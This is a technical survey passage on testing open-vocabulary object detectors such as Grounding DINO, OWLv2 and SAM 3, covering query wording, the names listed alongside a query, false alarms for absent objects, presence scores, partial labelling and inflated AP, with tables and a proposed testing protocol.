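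The formulas are exact only for one attention operation with fixed inputs, and the step from output to score is an approximation, but it works well in practice. When Zhang and colleagues removed the names of 587 objects from Grounding DINO-L's query, the predicted changes in the scores of competing names had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured changes, compared with 0.71 for the attention weight alone.

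They also tested whether naming things in the picture matters more than the length of the list. In every row of the next table, the detector could report only the eight queried categories, and the extra names served as context.

| Names given to the detector | Grounding DINO-L | LLMDet-L |
|---|---|---|
| The eight queried names | 55.8 | 63.6 |
| Plus names of other objects in the image | 68.2 | 74.6 |
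| Plus as many names of absent objects | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| All 80 names | 72.3 | 76.7 |

Listing the names of objects in the image recovered most of the loss, while listing the names of absent objects recovered almost none. When given all 80 names, Grounding DINO-L scored almost the same whether it could report all of them or only eight, so competition between labels explains little.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues looked for where the effect arises in Grounding DINO-L. They deleted an object's own name at one stage at a time and left the final comparison with the names unchanged. In the layers that refine the candidate boxes, this raised the chance that a wrong label would cover the object by 15.8 percentage points more than deleting the name of an absent object did. At the two earlier stages where words and image mix, the difference was about 1 point or less and could be due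 to chance.

### Adding context without adding answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix, NoM, that supplies the missing names automatically. CLIP compares the image with the 1,203 LVIS names and picks the eight closest. NoM then removes any related to a queried name, such as synonyms, broader or narrower terms, and parts. The detector processes the remaining names together with the query but can report only what the user asked for.

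The removal step matters because a closely related name can lower the correct name's score. In one image, a train scored 0.148 when the list included names such as "bullet train" and "railcar", and 0.898 when it didn't.

With eight queried names, NoM raised AP50 from 55.8 to 68.6 for Grounding DINO-L and from 63.6 to 72.2 for LLMDet-L, recovering 79% and 66% of the AP50 lost to omission. NoM needs no training and adds about 40 milliseconds per image. Adding 24 filler tokens instead raised Grounding DINO-L's AP50 only to 63.8.

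The proposed names need not be exact, since roughly correct descriptions of the scene evidently help too. Only about 8% of the names matched a labelled category that was in the image and outside the query, and deleting the COCO names from CLIP's list lowered the score by about one point.

NoM can also reduce accuracy. With all 80 names already in the query, it lowered AP50 by 2.3 points for Grounding DINO-L and 0.9 for LLMDet-L. On photographs of potholes, where "pothole" was the only category, Grounding DINO-L lost 10.2 points. Even its gain on COCO came from removing false boxes, and it found 49 fewer of the 3,871 queried objects than it did without NoM. That may not suit a user who needs to find every object. A tester who uses NoM should report the result as that of the detector and NoM together.

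List length can have the opposite effect on a general vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL either eight or 80 names before the image and allowed it to answer with only the same eight. The longer list lowered F1 from 37.5 to 28.3 on 1,900 images. By swapping the stored image features between runs, they found that the longer list's effect on those features raised F1 by 2.5 points, but its effect while the model wrote its answer lowered F1 by 11.7 points. Comparing such a model with Grounding DINO-L at a single list length will favour one of them.

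### Searching a forest for a person and their belongings

When a search team's drone films the ground beneath trees, the operator can ask for "person" alone or add things that a missing hiker might have dropped. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how the added names affect the search for the person.

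The ForestBelongings dataset shows clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags placed in forests and filmed with a handheld camera from about the height of a low-flying drone. It has 31,897 images and 39,831 boxes. The combined test set adds test images from an earlier dataset of people in forests, and has 14,980 images with 20,895 boxes around people. The table gives AP for "person". GLIP, Grounding DINO and OmDet-Turbo are fusion-based, and OWLv2 is alignment-based.

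| Query | Grounding DINO | GLIP | OmDet-Turbo | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 56.5 | 48.6 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| person, clothes | 58.7 | 57.1 | 52.5 | 58.0 |
| person, hat | 55.5 | 57.5 | 51.4 | 58.0 |
| person, shoes | 56.5 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| person, gloves | 56.9 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.0 |
| person, bag | 55.2 | 55.8 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| All six names | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 |

Kim and colleagues report a range of about 3 points for each fusion-based detector, but that excludes the query that lists "person" by itself. With that query included, GLIP's range is 10 points. No companion name is best for all three detectors. OWLv2 scores the same whatever other names are listed, because it compares each name with the image separately.

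Scores for the belongings depend more on which other names are listed. Grounding DINO scored 22.8 on shoes when "shoes" was the only name, 13.1 when "person" was added and 6.8 with all six names. OmDet-Turbo's score on clothes instead rose from 23.0 with "clothes" alone to 33.6 with all six names.

AP can change little even when many detections change. At a score threshold of 0.5, adding names to the query made OmDet-Turbo lose an average of 11.4% of the people it had found with "person" alone, and 36.0% with the worst list. Its AP, which depends only on the ranking of boxes, varied by less than 3 points across the same queries.

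Further training did not remove the dependence on the list. Kim and colleagues trained each detector on forest images, always with all six names in the same order. GLIP's AP for "person" rose from 56.8 to 67.9 with the full list but only from 48.6 to 50.2 with "person" alone. For "clothes", the trained GLIP scored 70.3 with the full list and 22.1 with that name alone. It had evidently adapted to the list as well as to the forest images. Training did make individual detections more stable, with OmDet-Turbo's worst loss falling from 36.0% to 2.3%.

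To show how the extra names affect false alarms, the table counts boxes labelled "person" with a score of at least 0.25 in the 4,400 test images without people. The trained figures are averages over three training runs.

| Detector | "person" alone | All six names |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 3,977 | 1,467 |
| Grounding DINO, trained | 5,172 | 301 |
| GLIP | 89,942 | 91,457 |
| GLIP, trained | 27,913 | 3,172 |
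| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 2,642 |
| OmDet-Turbo, trained | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 0 | 0 |
| OWLv2, trained | 216 | 216 |

When the query named only "person", 74% of untrained Grounding DINO's false alarms covered one of the belongings. This is the same kind of error as calling the vase a bowl. Naming the belongings in the query too removed many of the false alarms. It did not help untrained GLIP, whose false alarms were mostly on bare background.

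OWLv2's count of zero is less impressive because its scores are generally low. Before training, it found none of the 20,895 people at a threshold of 0.5. The counts are therefore better for comparing queries within one detector than for ranking detectors.

### Synonyms, plurals and templates

OWLv2 is less stable when the name itself is reworded. In the forest images, it scored 24.4 on clothes when the query said "clothes" and 15.3 when it said "clothing". For Grounding DINO, replacing "clothes" with "garment" raised the score from 4.1 to 31.3. GLIP fell from 56.8 to 22.2 when "hiker" replaced "person".

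Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, tested wording more systematically, with 30 categories on 800 COCO images and another 30 on 1,000 LVIS images. They queried one category at a time, only on images that contained it, with several wordings meant to be equivalent. For each category, they subtracted the AP50 of the worst wording from that of the best. The last column of the table gives the average of this gap over the LVIS categories.

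| Detector | Plain name | Plural | "a photo of a …" | "the … in the image" | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 62.3 | 58.6 | 35.5 | 50.0 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 39.5 | 33.0 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 12.2 |
| OWLv2 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 5.1 |
| YOLO-World | 53.4 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 47.5 | 13.0 |

The "photo" template, which is common in systems built on CLIP, helps OWL-ViT but badly hurts Grounding DINO. One possible reason is that Grounding DINO picks candidates by their best match with any piece of the query, so it may pick some because they match the word "photo". Using this template for every detector would put Grounding DINO at a disadvantage.

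The gap also depends on how many wordings the tester tries, since a longer list is more likely to include a very good or very bad one. Grounding DINO's gap on COCO was 23.4 points with about six wordings per category but 9.5 with two chosen at random. Its gap on LVIS with two wordings was 16.8, and three of the four detectors had a larger gap on LVIS than on COCO when the number of wordings was equal. LVIS has less familiar category names, so wording may matter more for the categories that a test of novelty needs. If so, a base-to-novel drop measured with one wording per category partly reflects the choice of words.

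Thakur and Singhal also tried combining the boxes from several wordings and giving more weight to boxes that several wordings produced. On LVIS, this raised Grounding DINO's AP50 by 5.0 points over its average for a single wording, but lowered OWLv2's by 2.4. The method requires a separate run for each wording.

### Ambiguous words and words that change the question

People often disagree about which wordings are equivalent. In *LexiDet-OVD*, two raters judged the 313 wordings that were meant to be equivalent, and both accepted 219 as equivalent and natural. Their agreement on equivalence was no better than chance, given how often each rater chose each answer. Thakur and Singhal settled the disagreements and kept 306 wordings. Dropping the other seven barely changed the average gaps.

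They dropped all five wordings for "mouse" because the word could mean the animal or the computer device. If the labels cover only the device, a detector that boxes a pet mouse is marked wrong, even though its output fits the query. According to *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025), SAM 3 has several output branches that learn competing readings of an ambiguous phrase, and a classifier picks one of them. That reading may still not be the one the user intended. A tester should write "computer mouse" if that is what the labels cover, and test "mouse" separately to see which meaning the detector's boxes match.

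Broader and narrower words also change what the detector is asked to find. OWLv2's AP50 on COCO fell from 78.7 with equivalent wordings to 29.9 with broad ones such as "vehicle" for "bicycle". Most of that drop may not be the detector's fault, because a detector asked for vehicles should also box buses, which the scoring counted as errors. The same caution applies to the forest results, where "jacket" is narrower than "clothes" and so should find fewer of the labelled objects.

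The wording of a query can greatly affect a detector's accuracy, and the best wording differs between detectors. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026) tested 40 queries for cowpea flowers that varied in grammar and in their wording for the plant's name, colour, size and growth stage. The table gives AP50 on 268 real field photographs, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

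| Detector | "a flower" | Best of the 40 wordings | AP50 with that wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 36.8 | "a closed bud" | 49.1 |
| OWLv2 | 0.1 | "a closed bud" | 35.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 4.1 | "flower" | 16.9 |
| YOLO-World | 6.1 | "a cowpea flower" | 15.1 |

Deleting the word "a" quadrupled Grounding DINO's score. A high score can come from words that do not express what the user wants. OWLv2's score, for example, rose from almost nothing to 35.0 with a phrase that describes something else. Lundqvist and colleagues suspect that "bud" works because buds, like these flowers, look small in pictures. They advise against using it in practice because the detector would also mark real buds and other small green parts.

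Longer descriptions helped some detectors. SAM 3 reached 53.2 with "a single yellow cowpea flower with visible petals", and 54.4 when the phrase ended with a blossom emoji. YOLO-World did best with a description that also ruled out buds, leaves and other green parts. The extra words might have helped for another reason, so these gains don't prove that YOLO-World handles negation.

If a tester tries 40 wordings on the test images and picks the best, its score will overstate how well it works. Lundqvist and colleagues partly avoided this by choosing the longer descriptions on computer-generated plants before trying them on real photographs. Even so, none of the detectors came close to the score of 76.3 from a conventional detector trained on labelled cowpea flowers.

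Some systems have firmer limits on wording. Carion and colleagues' model card for SAM 3 rules out complex text queries and referring expressions, so "the ladle nearest the stove" would not be a fair test. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) notes that SegEarth-OV3, a system for aerial and satellite images, relies on category names rewritten by hand, and small edits to some of them noticeably lower its performance.

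Training on varied wordings may make a model less sensitive to how a query is phrased. *Adapting Open-Weight MLLMs to Generate Point Prompts for Electron Microscopy Segmentation* (2026) used 35 different instructions to train a model to find mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells. The model's AP50 was 73.6 with the standard instruction and averaged 73.2 with five new ones. But this was a single target that the model had been trained to find, so the result is weak evidence about categories that a user has just named.

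### A protocol for queries

The following protocol assumes that the tester has already chosen the categories and images.

1. **Define each category in a sentence.** The definition should settle whether "mouse" includes animals and whether "clothes" includes a jacket that someone is wearing.
2. **Fix the wordings before running any detector.** Ask at least two people to check them against the definition, and keep a record of the rejected ones.
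3. **Use the same number of wordings for every category.** Four is a reasonable minimum: the plain name, its plural, a synonym and a short template. Some objects have no common name, like the kit-built ones that Akl and colleagues tested, and need several short descriptions instead.
4. **Keep broader, narrower and descriptive phrases separate.** They ask different questions and need their own labels.
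5. **Vary the list.** Test the name alone, the name with a few others that a user might plausibly add, and the full category list. The middle list should include look-alikes and other things likely to be in the scene.
6. **Record what the detector processed and what it was allowed to report.** As NoM shows, these can be different lists. Score the same categories on the same images in every condition.
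7. **Choose any special wording on separate images.** If a developer recommends a wording, report its score beside the average for the ordinary ones.
8. **Report the mean, the worst score and the spread, with the number of wordings.** Categories with few images need special care. YOLO-World's gap of 73 points for "stepladder" came from five images, with a 95% range of 36 to 100.
9. **Count the objects whose detection changes.** Do this at the score threshold that people will use.

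The last step can reveal changes that don't show up in averages. Suppose two wordings each find 70 of 100 ladles. If they find the same 70, the choice of wording makes no difference. If they have only 55 in common, each finds 15 that the other misses, so 30 ladles depend on the wording even though recall is the same. A change of wording can also change a box's score without moving the box. In one photograph from *LexiDet-OVD*, OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person for "person" and "human", but with scores of 0.199 and 0.087, so only "person" passed the threshold of 0.10.

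Testing several wordings and lists takes more computing but no more labelling. With four wordings and three lists, the 4,000 combinations of category and picture suggested earlier become 48,000 runs. At the 0.56 seconds per image that Zhang and colleagues measured for Grounding DINO-L, these would take about seven and a half hours on one graphics processor. An alignment-based detector needs much less computing, because the tester can reuse its image features.

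## Asking for things that are not in the picture

In all 4,000 combinations of category and picture suggested earlier, the picture contains the named object. Suppose 100 of the pictures show a ladle, and the ladle is the largest object in 80 of them. A detector that ignores the query and always boxes the largest object would find 80 of the 100 ladles. If the tester asked it for a tractor in the same pictures, it would return 100 wrong boxes, which would reveal the problem.

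Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, ran this kind of check on parts of objects. They edited 175 photographs to make 452 copies, each with one essential part removed, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They gave three open-vocabulary detectors the name of the missing part. The table shows how often each detector reported that part at its default score threshold.

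| Detector | Part present | Part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| OWLv2 | 85.8% | 74.1% |
| YOLOE | 16.6% | 9.5% |

The edited copies show that Grounding DINO's answer hardly depended on whether the part was there, although it would look like the best of the three on the original photographs alone. YOLOE made few false reports, mostly because it made few reports of any kind. A tester therefore needs to ask for the same names in pictures with and without the thing named.

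This is a harsh test, since a bicycle strongly suggests a handlebar. It also counted any box with the right name, even one around the whole bicycle. But general vision-language models have difficulty too. Nine from 2026 recognised that the part was not visible in only 40 to 70% of the edited copies, while people did so in 98%.

### When few pictures contain the object

False alarms matter most when the object is rare. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 90% of the pictures that contain the object and in 5% of those that don't. If the object is in 1% of 10,000 pictures, the detector raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

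- 100 pictures contain the object, and the detector raises 90 correct alarms.
- 9,900 pictures do not contain it, and the detector raises 495 false alarms.
- The share of alarms that are right is 90 / (90 + 495) = 15%.

In general, if π is the share of pictures with the object, r the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If half the pictures contained the object, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A search drone over a forest is much closer to the 1% case, because most of its pictures show no one.

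A tester can measure r and f on separate sets of pictures and then put the expected π into the formula, so the test set doesn't need to match the real share. For 90% of alarms to be right when π is 1%, f has to be about 0.1%. It takes about 3,000 queries for absent objects with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that f is that low.

### From random names to near misses

The simplest way to make an absent query is to pick a random name from a list, but the named thing may still be in the picture because few datasets label everything. For each image in LVIS, annotators confirmed that certain categories are absent, so a tester can use those names.

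A randomly chosen name, such as "tractor" for a picture of a kitchen, is usually easy to reject because nothing in the picture resembles it. A hard negative names something that is absent but similar to what the picture shows. *OmniLabel*, by Schulter, Kumar B G and colleagues, was an early benchmark with hard negatives in free text. For a picture containing cups, for example, the researchers took five descriptions that people had written for cups in other pictures. They kept a description only if two people confirmed that it fitted nothing in the new picture. About 30% passed, so a tester who skips this check may count many correct boxes as false alarms.

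Schulter and colleagues also had to change the scoring. AP is normally computed for each category, but a description that fits nothing has no correct boxes and therefore no AP. They put the boxes for all free-text descriptions into one ranking, so that boxes for absent things lower the precision. Descriptions of absent things were the biggest difficulty for the detectors they tested, which included GLIP.

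Open-vocabulary detectors also struggle to tell apart objects with small differences, as Bianchi (2024) found using a benchmark introduced in *The Devil is in the Fine Grained Details*. Carion and colleagues included similar cases in SA-Co, the benchmark for SAM 3, by swapping one word of a phrase, for example changing "pink rose" to "red rose" or "pink flamingo".

To produce hard negatives for training SAM 3 on a large scale, they used a procedure that a tester can copy:

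1. Start from a phrase that fits the picture, such as "gray Siamese cat".
2. Find related categories in a catalogue of concepts, such as "tabby cat", "Chihuahua" and "dog", or ask a vision-language model for things that look similar.
3. Run the detector on each candidate phrase, and keep the phrase only if the detector wrongly outlines the original object.
4. Have people or trained AI checkers confirm that the thing is absent from the whole picture.

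The third step makes the test hardest for the detector that did the selecting, so a tester who wants to compare several detectors should skip that step.

Absent queries are faster to label than present ones because there is nothing to outline. For detailed food terms, annotators working without suggested outlines needed 71 seconds for an absent phrase and 236 seconds for a present one.

### A tractor in a picture of a dog

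In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) studied what happens when the picture contains nothing named in the query. The title refers to a photograph of a golden retriever in which Grounding DINO confidently detected a tractor.

For each image, they asked for the names that LVIS lists as absent, one at a time. At a threshold of 0.25, one version of LLMDet returned an average of 2.4 false boxes per query. At that rate, it would return almost 24,000 false boxes for the 9,900 pictures in the earlier example that don't contain the object.

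Standard benchmarks hide this problem, because nearly every picture contains something on the full list of names. Ruis and colleagues found that the false tractor usually disappears once the query also names something in the picture, such as "grass", but adding more absent names does not help. Their explanation, similar to the one for the vase that became a bowl, is that if "tractor" is the only word, every region of the image has to take in some information about tractors.

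The false boxes seem to depend more on the picture than on the word. Common and rare names each produced about 2.3 false boxes per image. The number of false boxes rose with the number of medium-sized and large objects in the picture, with a moderate correlation of 0.34. This resembles the behavior of the invented detector that boxes the largest object regardless of the query.

To compare detectors fairly, Ruis and colleagues raised each detector's threshold until false boxes fell to a chosen rate. They then used the remaining boxes to compute AP on objects that were in the picture.

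| Detector | AP with no limit on false boxes | AP at one false box per 20 absent queries | AP at one per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDet (Swin-B) | 46.6 | 12.5 | 4.7 |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 39.6 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| GLIP (tiny) | 33.3 | 18.0 | 11.6 |
| OV-DINO (tiny) | 34.9 | 31.6 | 27.4 |
| YOLO-World (large) | 24.5 | 23.8 | 18.9 |

With no limit, LLMDet beats OV-DINO by almost 12 points. At one false box per 20 absent queries, it trails by 19.

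Ruis and colleagues blame the layers that mix words into image features, since the first three detectors are fusion-based and they class the other two as alignment-based. The alignment-based label is doubtful for YOLO-World, because Zhang and colleagues found that deleting an object's name while the model processes the image changes its scores, which does not happen with OWLv2. Some detectors may therefore mix words into image features and still return few false boxes.

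As a remedy, Ruis and colleagues added attention sinks, extra tokens that don't stand for any object, to the query. If a region matches a sink instead of "tractor", the detector reports nothing there. At one false box per 20 queries for absent objects, this raised LLMDet's AP from 12.5 to 34.9 and Grounding DINO's from 9.8 to 15.2. The best kind of sink differs between detectors, but 64 images are enough to choose one. Most of the remaining errors were near misses, such as a Labrador reported as a cocker spaniel.

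Sinks also reduce a related error that Zhang and colleagues studied, in which the detector gives a queried name to an object that the query leaves out. With eight names in the query, Grounding DINO-L did this to 52 of every 100 unqueried objects. Adding 24 sinks lowered the number to 25, adding names of things likely to be in the scene lowered it to 11, and adding both lowered it to 7.

A detector that rejects familiar names when the objects are absent may still fail to reject unfamiliar ones. When Ruis and colleagues limited false boxes to one per 20 queries for absent objects, Grounding DINO kept 76% of its AP on COCO categories but only 25% on LVIS categories, although both tests use COCO photographs. They attribute the difference to its training on COCO. Three other fusion-based detectors also kept less of their AP on LVIS, by at most 17 percentage points. Testers should therefore measure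 false alarms separately for base and novel names.

### How SAM 3 decides whether the object is there

As mentioned earlier, SAM 3 multiplies every candidate's score by a presence score:

P(candidate matches the phrase) = P(candidate matches, if the thing is in the image) × P(the thing is in the image)

The last term is the presence score. If a candidate scores 0.9 and the presence score is 0.3, their product is 0.27. That is below SAM 3's usual threshold of 0.5, so the user gets no outline.

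Carion and colleagues separated recognising an object from outlining it because recognition often requires the whole image, while outlining depends on a small part. They trained the presence score (whether the named thing is in the picture at all) on every picture, but trained each candidate object's own score only on pictures that contain the named thing. When they also trained the candidates to score low on the other pictures, both the presence decisions and the outlines became slightly worse.

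Presence decisions are scored by their correlation with the truth, as in the food experiment. The correlation is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guesses. Adding the presence score raised it from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the score for outlines from 65.4 to 63.4. The combined metric still rose by 1.5 points.

The number of hard negatives in training made a much bigger difference:

| Hard negatives per training image | Correlation for presence | Score for outlines |
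|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The score for outlines uses only pictures that contain the named thing. These four models would therefore have scored the same on a test that asked only for things in the picture, though the first model is far worse at telling whether the thing is there. Most of the improvement came from the first five hard negatives.

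SAM 3 still has trouble with near misses. On the part of SA-Co that includes swaps between similar phrases, such as "pink rose" and "red rose", its correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.95 for people. Carion and colleagues raised SAM 3's correlation to 0.91 by taking the presence score from a vision-language model they had trained to check SAM 3's labels. Much of the weakness can therefore be fixed, though this requires running a second model.

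### What refusing costs

In 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs in SAM 3's main human-checked training set, the phrase names something that is not in the image. A model trained this way rejects many wrong phrases, but it may also reject unusual phrases that are correct.

Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, measured how often this happens. They count a phrase as accepted if SAM 3 returns at least one outline with a score of 0.5 or more. They also looked at a second output, a map that marks each pixel as part of the named thing or not, before SAM 3 applies the presence score to it. On pictures of transparent objects, two phrases gave very different results:

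| Phrase | Pictures on which SAM 3 accepted it | IoU of the internal map |
|---|---|---|
| "glass" | 93% | 0.878 |
| "see-through object" | 1% | 0.840 |

The map is almost as accurate for the second phrase, so SAM 3 evidently located the region and then suppressed the result. Similarly, SAM 3 accepted a camouflaged animal's own name on 67% of pictures and "camouflaged animal" on 6%, although the map's IoU was similar for both (0.797 and 0.767). Wu and colleagues tried 18 pairs of a noun and a descriptive phrase, and SAM 3 accepted the noun more often in every pair. SAM 3.1 shows almost the same pattern across their main test sets.

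This affects any test of novel categories where people must describe objects that have no common name, such as the kit-built assemblies from the robot study. A low score there may come from the presence decision rather than from a failure to find the object. But SAM 3 rejects ordinary names less often, with a median acceptance rate of 99% for categories of objects and similar concepts. The lowest rates were for phrases such as "salient object" and "edges", which few users would type to find an object.

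Wu and colleagues then set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else. On one set of camouflaged animals, the IoU of SAM 3's outlines for "camouflaged object" rose from 0.010 to 0.469. The next table shows the effect across their seven tasks, which include shadows, mirrors and transparent objects. UNVEIL, their own system, adds a trained copy of parts of SAM 3. The third row shows SAM 3 after further training on the same data.

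| System | Answers when the thing is present | Returns nothing when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 as released | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3 with presence set to 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
| SAM 3 after further training | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| UNVEIL | 98.8% | 84.7% |

Setting the presence score to 1 is useful for diagnosis, but it produces too many false answers for normal use. Further training gives a better balance on these tasks, but it lowered the correlation for presence from 0.815 to 0.740 on the human-checked part of SA-Co. UNVEIL avoids this loss because it leaves SAM 3 unchanged.

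### Telling a refusal from a failure to see

A tester who can change the presence score can run the same check on any query that returns nothing, by setting the score to 1 and seeing whether the highest-ranked outline covers the object. If it doesn't, SAM 3 probably failed to find the object.

If the outline does cover the object, the tester still needs to rule out that the system is just outlining whatever is most prominent. With presence set to 1, SAM 3 returned something for 77.6% of queries about absent things, so an outline alone is weak evidence that the system recognized what the user named. A simple control is to ask for something absent from the same picture, also with presence set to 1.

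| "See-through object" gives | "Tractor" gives | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The glass bowl | Something else, or nothing | SAM 3 found the bowl, and the presence score suppressed it |
| The glass bowl | The glass bowl | The outline may reflect prominence rather than the phrase |
| Something else | Anything | SAM 3 did not find the bowl from this phrase |

The control should cover many pictures, because two phrases can lead to the same object by chance. It would also strengthen the results from Wu and colleagues, who measured the maps' accuracy only on pictures that contain the named thing.

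Some systems return low-scoring outlines but do not let the user change the presence score. The presence score multiplies every candidate's score in an image by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. The tester can still lower the threshold almost to zero and examine the highest-ranked outline.

If the system returns only its final detections, the tester can replace the description with a plain noun or, where possible, add an example box. If "glass" works and "see-through object" does not, the system can find the bowl but fails on the phrase. This does not show whether the phrase failed at the presence decision or earlier.

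### Which queries to ask

A reasonable mix for each combination of category and picture is one query for an object that is present, one for a random absent object and one for a near miss. For a photograph of a steel ladle, these could be "ladle", "umbrella" and "serving spoon". Swapped descriptions, such as "wooden ladle", are also useful near misses, but the tester should compare them with the correct description, "steel ladle", rather than with the plain noun.

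The names for absent queries should come from the same base and novel categories as the names for present ones, so that each name is tested both on pictures that show the object and on pictures that do not. If "ladle" were used only in absent queries, a detector that never reacts to the word would get full marks on it.

Two people should confirm that each requested item is absent from the picture. If only 30% of the near misses pass this check, as in *OmniLabel*, the tester has to propose about 13,300 to keep 4,000. Simple nouns will probably pass more often than free descriptions, because people can more easily agree on whether they fit.

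Testers should prompt fusion-based detectors with the name of each absent object twice, once alone and once with the name of something in the picture. The first prompt shows what the detector does when a user types a single word, and the second shows whether adding the name of a visible object suppresses the false box.

The tester should report the detection rate and the two false alarm rates separately, at the threshold that people will use, because a single average would depend on how many queries of each kind the test included. With 4,000 random absent queries, a false alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points if the queries are independent. The margin is wider if many queries share a picture or a name, so the tester should spread them over as many pictures and names as possible.

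## Labelling the images and scoring the answers

The test planned so far needs 12,000 correct answers, three for each of the 4,000 combinations of category and picture. Checking every picture for all 100 categories would take up to 400,000 judgements. When a benchmark has thousands of categories, its designers cannot check every picture for each one, so they have to decide how to score a box that nobody has checked.

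### Labels for only some of the categories

*LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) treats its dataset as a collection of small datasets, one for each category. For "ladle", annotators prepare a positive set of pictures, in which they outline every ladle, and a negative set, in which they confirm that there are no ladles. The scoring program evaluates "ladle" boxes only in these two sets and ignores them in all other pictures.

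The scoring program does not treat every unlabelled object as background. If it did, it would penalise detectors unfairly, for example by counting a correct box around an unlabelled ladle as a false positive.

Scoring each category on only some of the pictures also leaves most false positives uncounted. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 pictures, 20 of which show a ladle, and the negative set for "ladle" has 200 pictures, or 1% of the dataset, the LVIS target. A detector that wrongly reports a ladle in 5% of the pictures without one makes about 1,000 errors, but only about 10 of them affect its score. In a simulation on COCO pictures, Gupta and colleagues found that AP fell by only about 2 points when the negative set grew from 50 pictures per category to 5,000. The effect could be larger for open-vocabulary detectors that often return boxes for categories that are not in the picture.

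Even in the positive sets, some labels are incomplete. Annotators marked 91% of picture-category pairs as fully labelled. In the rest, which are often crowded scenes, a detector loses credit for missing a labelled object but not for drawing extra boxes.

Category names can also overlap. A toy deer is both a toy and a deer, and every canoe is a boat. LVIS merges synonyms into one category, but a detector should still report a canoe under both "canoe" and "boat" if annotators labelled both. A tester should decide how to handle these overlaps before labelling starts, because they also determine which metrics make sense.

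For a smaller test, annotators can judge just the 12,000 planned pairs of query and picture. For each pair, they should box every instance, confirm that there are none, or mark the pair as uncertain. The scoring program can then skip the uncertain pairs.

### How far people agree on what a phrase covers

Carion and colleagues used partial labelling for SA-Co too. Annotators labelled each picture for only a handful of the 207,000 phrases, but they outlined every object that matched each phrase in that handful. The most carefully labelled part, SA-Co Gold, has about 52,000 phrases and 169,000 pairs of phrase and picture. In 84% of the pairs, the phrase names something that isn't in the picture.

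Three people independently labelled each item in SA-Co Gold, except for the hard negatives, which have one label each. The annotators sometimes disagreed about how many objects there were or whether a vehicle was a Jeep, so Carion and colleagues compare a system's answer with all three sets of labels and keep the best match. They score people similarly, using the two annotators who agree best on each item. The human score is 72.8 out of 100 for outlines and 74.0 for boxes.

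The human score depends heavily on how annotators are paired. On the items with three sets of labels, the best-matching pairs score 76.2 and randomly chosen pairs score 55.5. Many phrases evidently have more than one reasonable reading, so a test with one annotator per item will penalise some answers that another annotator would have accepted.

SAM 3 scores 54.1 for outlines and 55.7 for boxes, about three quarters of the human score. SAM 3 was allowed the best of three matches, so its 54.1 being close to the 55.5 for random pairs does not show that it performs as well as people. A version of SAM 3 reached 62.3 when two other models checked its answers.

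*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) presents a newer model, Vision Banana, which generates images. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first decides which phrases apply to the picture, and Vision Banana then outlines the objects. Together they have the best results among systems that did not train on SA-Co data, ahead of OWLv2 and DINO-X.

SA-Co Gold is a weaker test of new names than its size suggests. Only 7% of its phrases are missing from SAM 3's human-checked, external and video training data, and that figure doesn't account for the 38 million phrases in the machine-labelled training set. Still, 7% is about 3,600 phrases, which is enough to score separately. In SA-Co Bronze, which reuses existing datasets, 57% of the phrases are new by the same definition.

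### One set of detections under three metrics

A hypothetical detector receives four pictures and two queries, "steel ladle" and "wooden ladle". Picture 1 shows one ladle of each kind, picture 2 a steel one, picture 3 a wooden one, and picture 4 a serving spoon. The detector draws a perfect box around every object but gives each box both names, always scoring "steel ladle" higher.

| Picture | Object in the box | Score for "steel ladle" | Score for "wooden ladle" |
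|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | steel ladle | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | wooden ladle | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | steel ladle | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 3 | wooden ladle | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 4 | serving spoon | 0.40 | 0.30 |

For "steel ladle", the correct boxes rank first and third, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. For "wooden ladle", they rank second and fourth, so AP is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.50. The detector cannot tell wood from steel, yet its mean AP is 66.7 on the usual 100-point scale.

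Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?*, call this the inflated AP problem. Their benchmark, OVDEval, includes descriptions that exclude each other, such as "cat that is sitting" and "cat that is not sitting". GLIP gave the same cat both labels. For each real object, their alternative metric, NMS-AP, takes all the boxes that overlap it with an IoU above 0.5, whatever their labels, and keeps only the highest-scoring one before computing AP. In the ladle example, only the "steel" box remains for each ladle. AP for "steel ladle" stays at 0.83, AP for "wooden ladle" drops to zero, and the mean becomes 41.7.

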